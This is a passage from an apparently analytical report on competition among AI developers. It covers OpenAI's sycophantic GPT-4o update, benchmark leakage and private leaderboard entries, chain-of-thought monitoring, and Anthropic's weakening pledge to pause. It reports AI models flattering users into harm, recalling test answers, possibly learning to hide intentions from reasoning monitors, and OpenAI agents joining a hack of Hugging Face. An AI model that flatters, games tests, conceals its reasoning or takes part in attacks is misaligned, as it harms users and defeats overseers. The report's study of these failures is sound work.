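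This estimate probably overstates how well the honest competitor would do, because it removes only the posts that the disinformation probe caught, and some of the others may have won by exaggerating in words. The honest competitor would also have to pay human reviewers to find and replace the bad posts. But the estimate suggests that most of Qwen's advantage didn't depend on invented figures, so a rival could have copied much of it without giving up that standard of accuracy.

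Where copying isn't enough, Carlsmith considers preventing or limiting competition. For example, people might forbid the creation of locust-like agents, or restrict growth and the build-up of military power. He finds such control frightening because it could become totalitarian or halt learning and experiment. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of it, at least against locust-like values.

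A commenter on the talk thought this overstated the danger. They put the chance that space warfare favours defenders at about 80%, in which case careful agents could keep what they had, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. In a market, customers who rarely switch protect a firm much as strong defences would. In New York, competition had no clear effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners change garages less readily. Loyal customers would similarly protect a satisficing developer, though it could still lose new customers to its rival.

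### When rival providers help the user

So far, this report has discussed competition as a threat to the careful developer. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2025) describes conditions under which competition benefits users even if no developer is careful. In its model, a user has to make a decision and can consult several AI systems that have information she lacks, but the providers of those systems want to influence her decision. Each provider first commits to a rule for how its system will converse, much as a company releases a finished model. The user knows these rules, questions the systems and then makes the best decision she can.

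The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' aims is close to the user's aims. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical AI systems sponsored by different drug companies. Each company prefers better treatment, other things being equal, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its drugs. Each prescription one company gains is lost by another, so these biases cancel out in the average and leave the doctor's aim of treating patients well.

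An example with two companies, A and B, shows why this helps the doctor. Suppose both systems withhold information, and patients would gain 4 units of benefit if either system told her everything. She would then prescribe less of A's drug and more of B's, so A would lose 6 units from lower sales and B would gain 6. Each company values the patients' gain as well as its own sales, so full disclosure would leave A 2 units worse off and B 10 units better off, which gives B a reason to tell her. Whatever the size of the shift in sales, the two companies' gains add up to twice the patients' gain, so at least one company always benefits from being open. The only stable outcomes are those in which the doctor already decides as well as she could with full information.

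If the average differs from the user's aims by at most a small amount ε, she does at most 2ε worse than she could with a perfectly aligned system. This version of the result assumes that a perfectly aligned system could tell her the best action. Collina and colleagues prove similar results for users who choose imperfectly, and for users who test every system and then rely on the best one.

They also tested whether a mixture of AI systems can match a person's values better than any one system can. In one test, they reworded a prompt 100 times to create 100 AI judges and had each assess 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted mixture of judges agreed with the original prompt substantially better than any single judge. They found the same with film ratings and opinion polls. But the best mixture can never do worse than the best judge on the same data, because it can give that judge all the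 weight, so only the size of the improvement is informative. Rewordings of one prompt are also likely to err in different directions, whereas commercial providers may share a bias that no weighting can remove.

This model and El and Zou's experiment reach different conclusions largely because their sellers and buyers differ. In the model, the drug companies care at least a little about patients. El and Zou trained their AI sellers only to win, so the sellers' aims don't include the buyer's interests, and no weighted average of those aims can reproduce the buyer's interests. The doctor also knows how each system behaves and can discount what it tells her, while El and Zou's audience saw only two messages and had no record of which seller made things up.

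Where Collina and colleagues' conditions hold, the user doesn't depend on any one provider to be careful, so it would matter less to her if maximizers drove every satisficer out of the market. It could still matter to people who aren't customers, such as the residents in the complaints case.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the model to many users with different aims. A provider might personalize its system for each user, for instance by remembering past conversations. If it has to offer everyone the same system, the guarantee that every user does well requires a stronger condition and further assumptions.

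## Human review overruled by user metrics

El and Zou's models learned to please a simulated audience. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on the approval of real users, even though some of its own testers had doubts about it. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

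### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published a week after the release, describes most of the sequence of events. During training, the model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals score them on such things as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

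OpenAI then tested the new version. The results generally looked good in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, in which a small sample of users tried the new version. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly checked whether the model might help malicious users. No test that counted towards the launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Fortune pointed out that flattering users was already against OpenAI's published rules for the model.

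Expert testers also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed that impression against the favourable numbers and launched the update because the users in the trial had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April, and over the weekend users posted examples of absurd praise. When one asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and "most morally correct people ever to live", ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realized, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. OpenAI found that the model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

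Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that users in the trial had preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss that problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. In that case, the reviewers had identified the fault more precisely than "slightly off" suggests.

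### How the ratings outweighed the reviewers

OpenAI says the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen even if each change passes its own test. In a hypothetical case, a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total score, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Two changes that each add 20% would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

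The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The testers' impressions were valuable because they didn't depend on what users liked.

But the testers couldn't put a number on their concern, while users supplied millions of ratings at almost no cost to OpenAI. The software developer Willison (2025), commenting on the post-mortem, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The testers also seem to have been able only to advise against a release, not block it, so this was a weak form of human review. Following their advice would have meant losing the extra daily visits and delaying the update's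 other improvements.

User approval serves as the moral indicator here because OpenAI took it as evidence that ChatGPT was becoming better for people. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI never presented approval as a measure of morality, and approval is commercially valuable even when it doesn't reflect good advice. The people giving the ratings could also see the flattery themselves, unlike the residents who give up on a long complaint form. That makes ChatGPT an easier case, since people should notice the fault sooner.

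### How far competition was responsible

The post-mortem describes an error of judgement and doesn't mention rivals, but OpenAI was already comparing itself with them on user approval. A Wall Street Journal report, reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes how closely the company watched LM Arena, a public ranking in which people choose between two models' answers. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user preferences were not much better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena. Some employees warned that overusing these preferences could make the model unsafe, but OpenAI continued to rely on them in later updates. The thumbs-up signal therefore extended an existing practice.

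Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had also become an important measure inside OpenAI. But a company without rivals would want its users to return too, especially if it needed billions of dollars from investors. None of these accounts identifies a competing product or a loss of customers that led OpenAI to release HH. Competition probably contributed to the decision, but that is an inference. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) mentions a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, which OpenAI missed, but not whether the target influenced the April launch.

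The evidence of competitive pressure is much stronger for the following autumn. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

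In December, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI on LM Arena, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo from its own sources. According to the report that Low reposted, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said it should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. Training on such signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but it had also raised daily use by what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

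Executives also overruled employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, although those employees reportedly wanted time to make it better, not specifically safer. OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted its training to keep user signals from having too much influence. The December memo directly links competition to greater reliance on user approval, but it came more than seven months after the failed update, so it can't explain the earlier decision.

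### Whether the promised changes held

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try new versions early, and add sycophancy tests to its launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

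OpenAI did build the sycophancy tests. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the new model, gives the main version a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early trials on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common in conversations with free users and 75% less common with paying users. An October update, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced undesirable responses to people in distress by 65–80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

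But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5, so a low score could mean that the model flatters less or that it flatters in ways the scorer misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the improvement but warns that training against visible flattery could eventually make flattery harder to detect.

The record of later launches is mixed. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, its faster everyday model, even though it scored slightly worse than the October version on tests of mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot). It still scored better than the August version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm. In the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI responded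 that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during trials with users.

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compared several models on a set of deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm:

| Model | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 12.2% |

The difference between the last two models could be due to chance, but GPT-5.5 Instant still did worse than GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI again reported that trials with users showed no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate why the tests and trials gave different results.

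These trials tested for harmful responses as well as popularity, so relying on them doesn't simply repeat the mistake of April 2025, but they are still weak evidence about rare harms. OpenAI warned in November that its estimates have wide margins of error because such responses are so uncommon and its trials so small. It had estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial with 10,000 users, that would be about seven people, and if a new model raised the number to nine, nobody could distinguish the increase from chance.

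None of the reports on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 Instant or GPT-5.5 Instant gives a sycophancy score in its safety results or shows whether testers' doubts have ever stopped a launch. OpenAI has kept its promise to measure more of the model's behaviour, but outsiders can't tell whether testers' doubts have more influence than they did in April 2025.

Independent research suggests that the newer models are safer. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found the later GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce beliefs that might be delusional. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes some users who find ChatGPT less flattering and others who think the flattery has only become harder to spot.

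### What users' complaints corrected

One could see the episode as a success for the market. Users complained at once, and OpenAI began a full rollback three days after completing the rollout, without a regulator having to step in. Investors in mortgage securities, by comparison, waited years to learn that ratings were too generous. The embarrassment also gave OpenAI a reason to build tests it should already have had.

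But the March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Altman admitted that weekend that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering, and the March version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further and lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update was fully available for only a few days, so it probably accounts for a small part of this harm. How much ChatGPT contributed is disputed, since some of these people might have become ill anyway.

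In August, complaints pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but it reversed that decision within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In April, users had objected to obviously absurd praise. A chatbot that agrees with someone for months is harder to recognize as faulty, and the person most attached to it may be the least likely to complain. Market pressure therefore seems to have rewarded some of the flattery that users enjoyed, even though it corrected the kind they disliked.

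OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates demand because it is a share of all users, and OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI also removed the model because officials found its potential for harm hard to contain, as they had said in internal meetings. Earlier that month, a California judge had ordered the consolidation of 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and a killing. The plaintiffs have yet to prove that ChatGPT caused these events, and no public evidence shows how much the lawsuits influenced OpenAI's decision.

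The lawsuits show that, unlike the residents in the complaints case, ChatGPT's users or their families could read the conversations and identify the company responsible, so OpenAI may eventually bear more of the harm. GPT-4o still stayed in ChatGPT for more than nine months after the April rollback. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could use it through the company's programming interface even after its removal. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found that some users were already making their own replacements.

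## Withheld measures in AI testing and training

OpenAI's trial of the April update missed the flattery because the trial wasn't independent of the training. A withheld measure avoids this problem only while it stays out of training. AI developers rely on such measures when they test models on unfamiliar questions and when they keep a model's written reasoning away from the programs that grade the model. Competition gives developers reasons to be careless about both practices.

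### How a hidden test wears out

Once a test question and its answer enter a model's training data, the model may recall the answer instead of working it out, and its score no longer measures how it would do on a new question. This can happen when someone posts the test online, or through ordinary testing, because most commercial models run on their developer's servers and the tester has to send the questions there.

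A developer can use scores from a hidden test to inflate its published result, even if nobody sees the questions. Suppose it has ten versions of a model, each with a 50% chance of solving any question on a test of 100. Their scores will differ by luck, and the highest will be about 58 on average. If the developer submits all ten and publishes only the highest score, the model will seem about eight points better than it is. A firm that sells complaints systems could do the same if it saw paired-tester results for ten versions of its software.

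Hiding a test is also expensive, because someone has to write new questions as the old ones stop being useful and run the test where the questions can't leak. Outsiders then have to take the results on trust. Anyone can run a public test and check it for mistakes. This openness makes public tests cheap and convenient for comparing rivals, but also easy to contaminate.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem is a fault that someone reported in one of 12 open-source projects and a programmer then fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own repair. It succeeds if the new code passes automatic tests, which check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. The model can't see those tests while it works, but the projects are public, and many developers use them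 as training data.

In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems. It published the best 500 that August as SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies soon routinely reported their scores on it when they launched models. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, relies on tracking what models can do, so a misleading score could affect safety decisions as well as advertising.

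On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and advised other developers to do the same, giving its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the text for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of one problem and its fix when given only the problem's ID number. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that its questions hadn't given too much away.

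This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but doesn't say how much more likely. It also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone, though the model may have solved some of them by good guessing. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best published score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

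They were almost impossible because of a separate defect in the automatic tests, which rejected correct repairs. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that one of its earlier models, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

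Unlike leakage, which raises scores, faulty tests lower them. If those 82 problems are unsolvable without inside knowledge and the other 418 are sound, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%. The best models already scored 81%, so much of any further gain would have had to come from remembering what the tests required.

Secrecy protects a test against leakage but not against faulty items, which can be harder to find when fewer people see them. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro and began reporting results on its public part. OpenAI's checks had found less leakage there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

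Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any company trained on the answers deliberately. But a company that carefully removed them from its training data would probably have scored lower than rivals that didn't, and customers could not have known why. The careful city was at the same disadvantage compared with its neighbour. OpenAI gave up less by withdrawing, because progress on the test had slowed and the fault affected its competitors too.

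SWE-bench Verified remains in use. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its page about the test. OpenAI says it will invest in tests that experts write privately and trained people grade, an approach it calls "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

### Private entries in a public ranking

Chatbot Arena, the public ranking later renamed LM Arena, avoids the problem of leaked answers by having no fixed questions. Visitors type whatever they like and vote without knowing which models replied. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies could enter several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result.

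Meta had 27 private versions in the ranking between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The researchers found none from academic laboratories, and they suspect that the organisers had told only some providers that private testing was possible.

To measure how much a second entry helps, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the organisers. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other companies' models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is consistent with chance, and a company that published only the higher score would have benefited from luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

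How much a company could gain with more entries is less clear. The paper's summary of its simulations gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but the main text gives about 50 points from testing twenty.

Singh and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to try several versions before a launch. But when a company publishes the same score it used to choose the winner, luck tends to inflate that score. Requiring a new round of votes on the chosen version would remove most of this effect. Banks had a similar advantage when they tested mortgage pools on the rating agencies' models before asking for a rating.

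Private entries also give a company training data, because it receives every question visitors send to a model it runs. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from the ranking and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They also trained a model on data mixtures with different shares from the ranking. Raising that share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks. The votes had therefore become a training target, although people used the ranking as a general measure of quality.

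Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters models in the ranking and had complained that the organisers showed its models to visitors too rarely. The paper discloses this. Other companies' private entries are documented, but the researchers' claim of unfair treatment deserves more caution. They recommend that the organisers publish every score permanently and limit each provider to, for example, three private versions at once. Companies with many versions to test would lose an advantage, while companies with a single entry and customers who use the ranking to choose a model would gain.

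### Who keeps ARC Prize's tests closed

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that sells no models. Its ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In the first two versions, the model has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid, while the third consists of small interactive games. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, which sets out its testing policy, the foundation divides its puzzles by who may see them:

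| Set | Who can see the puzzles | What the foundation uses them for |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Practice and research |
| Semi-private | The foundation, and the servers of each company whose model it tests | Scores for commercial models |
| Private | A small number of trusted parties | Final scores in its prize competition |

The second version has 120 semi-private puzzles and 120 private ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns of some leakage from the semi-private set and calls the private set only "theoretically free from leakage". According to the report, the foundation releases results on the private set once, after the contest closes, to limit what competitors can learn from their scores. Teams must publish their solutions before they receive those scores.

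For commercial models, the foundation requires the company to agree not to keep the questions. It also releases a new version of the test roughly every year and compares scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. When it expects a model to do better on the public puzzles, a shrinking gap may mean the semi-private ones have leaked. These measures slow the loss of secrecy, but the foundation still has to trust companies to delete what they receive.

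*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, a prominent model, because Anthropic required that the company retain the questions people sent to it. The foundation wanted to protect its puzzles, and offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The article describes Anthropic's rules for the model as protective, so Anthropic's safeguard obstructed the foundation's. As a result, the foundation's ranking lacked a score that many readers would have wanted, and Anthropic lost an independent result it could have advertised.

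Individuals, charitable foundations and AI companies pay for this work. ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* named five AI laboratories as donors to the third version. The foundation says donors can't see hidden puzzles, influence scores or delay results, and it publishes their names. A donor isn't paying for a particular score, as a company that hires a rating agency is, but it could stop giving after a bad one. The academic panel that reviews the foundation's methods doesn't check each result.

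The budget also limits what the foundation can measure. It spends no more than $10,000 on a run and publishes the result of a single run instead of an average. A model that could solve half of all such puzzles might easily score 45% or 55% on a particular set of 120, so small differences between models mean little. The foundation can't test every model that people ask it to, because it lacks the money and because each test exposes the hidden puzzles again.

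ARC Prize expects competition to discourage companies from tuning a model to one test. It normally tests commercial models only from companies that earn over $10 million a month, on the theory that their customers need models that work well in general. Meta's 27 entries suggest that this pressure isn't always enough. But companies also want scores to announce at a launch, and a score from a closed test is more credible than one they report themselves. This gives them a commercial reason to support ARC Prize's secrecy, as long as a high score helps to sell the model.

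### Reasoning that graders don't see

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another program can read it to see whether the model is planning to cheat on a task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this could be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers, but warns that changes in training may weaken it.

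Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high-scoring attempts at a task. If the automated grader can see the model's reasoning, training rewards reasoning that raises the score. By Goodhart's law, the reasoning may then become a less reliable guide to what the model will do. A developer can keep the reasoning as a withheld measure by grading only the results and having monitors read the reasoning.

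Since 2025, OpenAI has recommended against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of its most advanced models. thezvi quotes the recommendation in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. OpenAI had found that such pressure may improve performance in the short run, but that some misbehaviour remained and the model could learn to conceal its intentions. A developer that follows the recommendation therefore gives up any short-run improvement and a direct way to correct reasoning it dislikes. OpenAI's recommendation includes no estimate of either loss.

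Reading the reasoning also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That figure covers the whole monitoring system, including checks on what models do with their tools. A developer could save money by monitoring less, and it would then have less reason to keep the reasoning away from the graders.

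In late September 2026 OpenAI included the practice in its first guidelines for training advanced models safely. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports the rule that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not how companies use the finished models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any such training run, but it describes the guidelines as early and likely to change. OpenAI has not given outsiders a way to enforce them.

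Anthropic has disclosed that it accidentally broke the same rule. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, collects the cases. During the training of Claude Mythos, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function, which sets the score in training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Another error had exposed far fewer chains of thought in Opus 4.6, and Redwood Research also describes a miscommunication over the earlier Opus 4.

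Anthropic treats these exposures as errors, so it evidently intends to keep reasoning out of the reward, although that is weaker than a public promise to do so. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the first technical error, but cites nothing showing that the company was hurrying to keep up with a rival. The cases show that a developer can expose a withheld measure by accident, and that outsiders may learn of this only if the developer finds and reports the error. Exposure doesn't prove that the reasoning became misleading, since that depends on what the graders rewarded.

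A developer has more to lose here than the firm that sells a complaints system, because models that misbehave during training can disrupt the developer's own research. OpenAI tightened security in its research systems after its agents took part in the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, and Help Net Security reports that this brought significant cost and delay. But Hugging Face was another company, so OpenAI didn't bear all of the harm.

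### A hidden test of moral behaviour

SWE-bench and ARC-AGI measure skill, and Chatbot Arena measures popularity. A model's reasoning is closer to a moral indicator because it can reveal an intention to deceive or cheat, but monitors use it to catch particular acts, not to score the model's character. The measures of misconduct described earlier were not fully withheld, since OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score and developers can treat the Petri auditor's score as a target. Developers may also keep some moral tests entirely secret, but the public can't rely on tests it doesn't know about.

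A tester could build a hidden moral test modeled on the paired-tester audit by sending a model pairs of requests for advice that differ only in a detail such as the person's name, and comparing the replies. The tester would keep the requests secret and replace them every year. Suppose people reviewed as many candidate items as they did for OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified, and each review took an hour at $50. A large AI company could easily afford the reviewing, which would cost about $250,000 a year, compared with $3.5 million for a single round of the city's audit.

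Moral advice would be harder to grade than code. Code either runs or doesn't, and three engineers reviewed each of OpenAI's 500 problems, yet at least 82 were faulty. People disagree much more about whether advice is fair or kind, and if the test items are secret, people who would object to them never get the chance. An outside panel could inspect the items under a confidentiality agreement, but the public would then have to trust the panel.

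Companies also have less commercial incentive to take such a test than to take ARC Prize's. A company can advertise a model that solves difficult puzzles, but a finding that its model gives worse advice to one group gives customers a reason to leave. If the company paid for the test, it would bear both the fee and the embarrassment, while much of the benefit would go to people who aren't its customers. If donors or taxpayers paid instead, the company would no longer control the tester, but it would still want to avoid the test. A city could require a hidden test before buying a complaints system, and pay for it as it pays for the audit. Some suppliers might then prefer to sell to cities that didn't require one.

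## Company pledges to pause development

A test protects people only if a bad result can delay or stop something. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a policy under which a bad result could do so. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company promised to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place first. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, yet later that year both Anthropic and OpenAI paused training.

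### The promise and its exceptions

The original RSP consisted of if-then rules. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. It includes programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined.

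Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, called for the company to "temporarily pause" training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment by Anthropic "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels.

Anthropic's pledge to pause always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly malicious developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds,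 or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also urge the US government to regulate.

The promise had therefore become a conditional commitment, which a company keeps only while its rivals do the same or some other stated condition holds. But the condition was in a footnote. Many people believed the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

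### What would still delay Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation.

An appendix on competitors describes when Anthropic must delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, which can take over or greatly speed up AI research. The main cases work out as follows:

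| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, and Anthropic has one or is about to | Yes, until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival at or near that level can make such an argument | Yes, until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
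| Anthropic has no clear lead, and at least one rival at or near that level can't make such an argument | No |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily, but it must make a significant effort to match it |

If Anthropic finished a highly capable model nine months before anyone else and couldn't yet show that it was safe, it would have to wait. If a rival caught up after eight months, the obligation would lapse, even if Anthropic's model was no safer than before. The second case requires strong evidence that every relevant rival has adequate safeguards, so a single careless company could release Anthropic from the duty to delay. A secretive one might too, because Anthropic would lack that evidence.

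Anthropic has also changed its default. Williams and Freund explain that it used to start from a high standard and could lower it if rivals were careless, but now starts from a lower standard and raises it if rivals are careful or far behind. They add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the promises that don't depend on rivals.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The sentence doesn't oblige it to pause.

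The definition of a highly capable model has changed more. Version 3.0 defined it as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is crossed if either AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. If computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the speed would make it about 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

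The July revision also clarified that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere, for example by keeping progress constant when it would otherwise have halved. AI could therefore do much of Anthropic's research without triggering the appendix, as long as it couldn't replace the whole research staff.

Anthropic took on new duties in exchange. Every three to six months it must publish a report on the risks of its models. If it argues that going ahead is acceptable partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must explain what it knows about those rivals. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must then approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse, but they don't require it to delay.

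### Anthropic's case for the change

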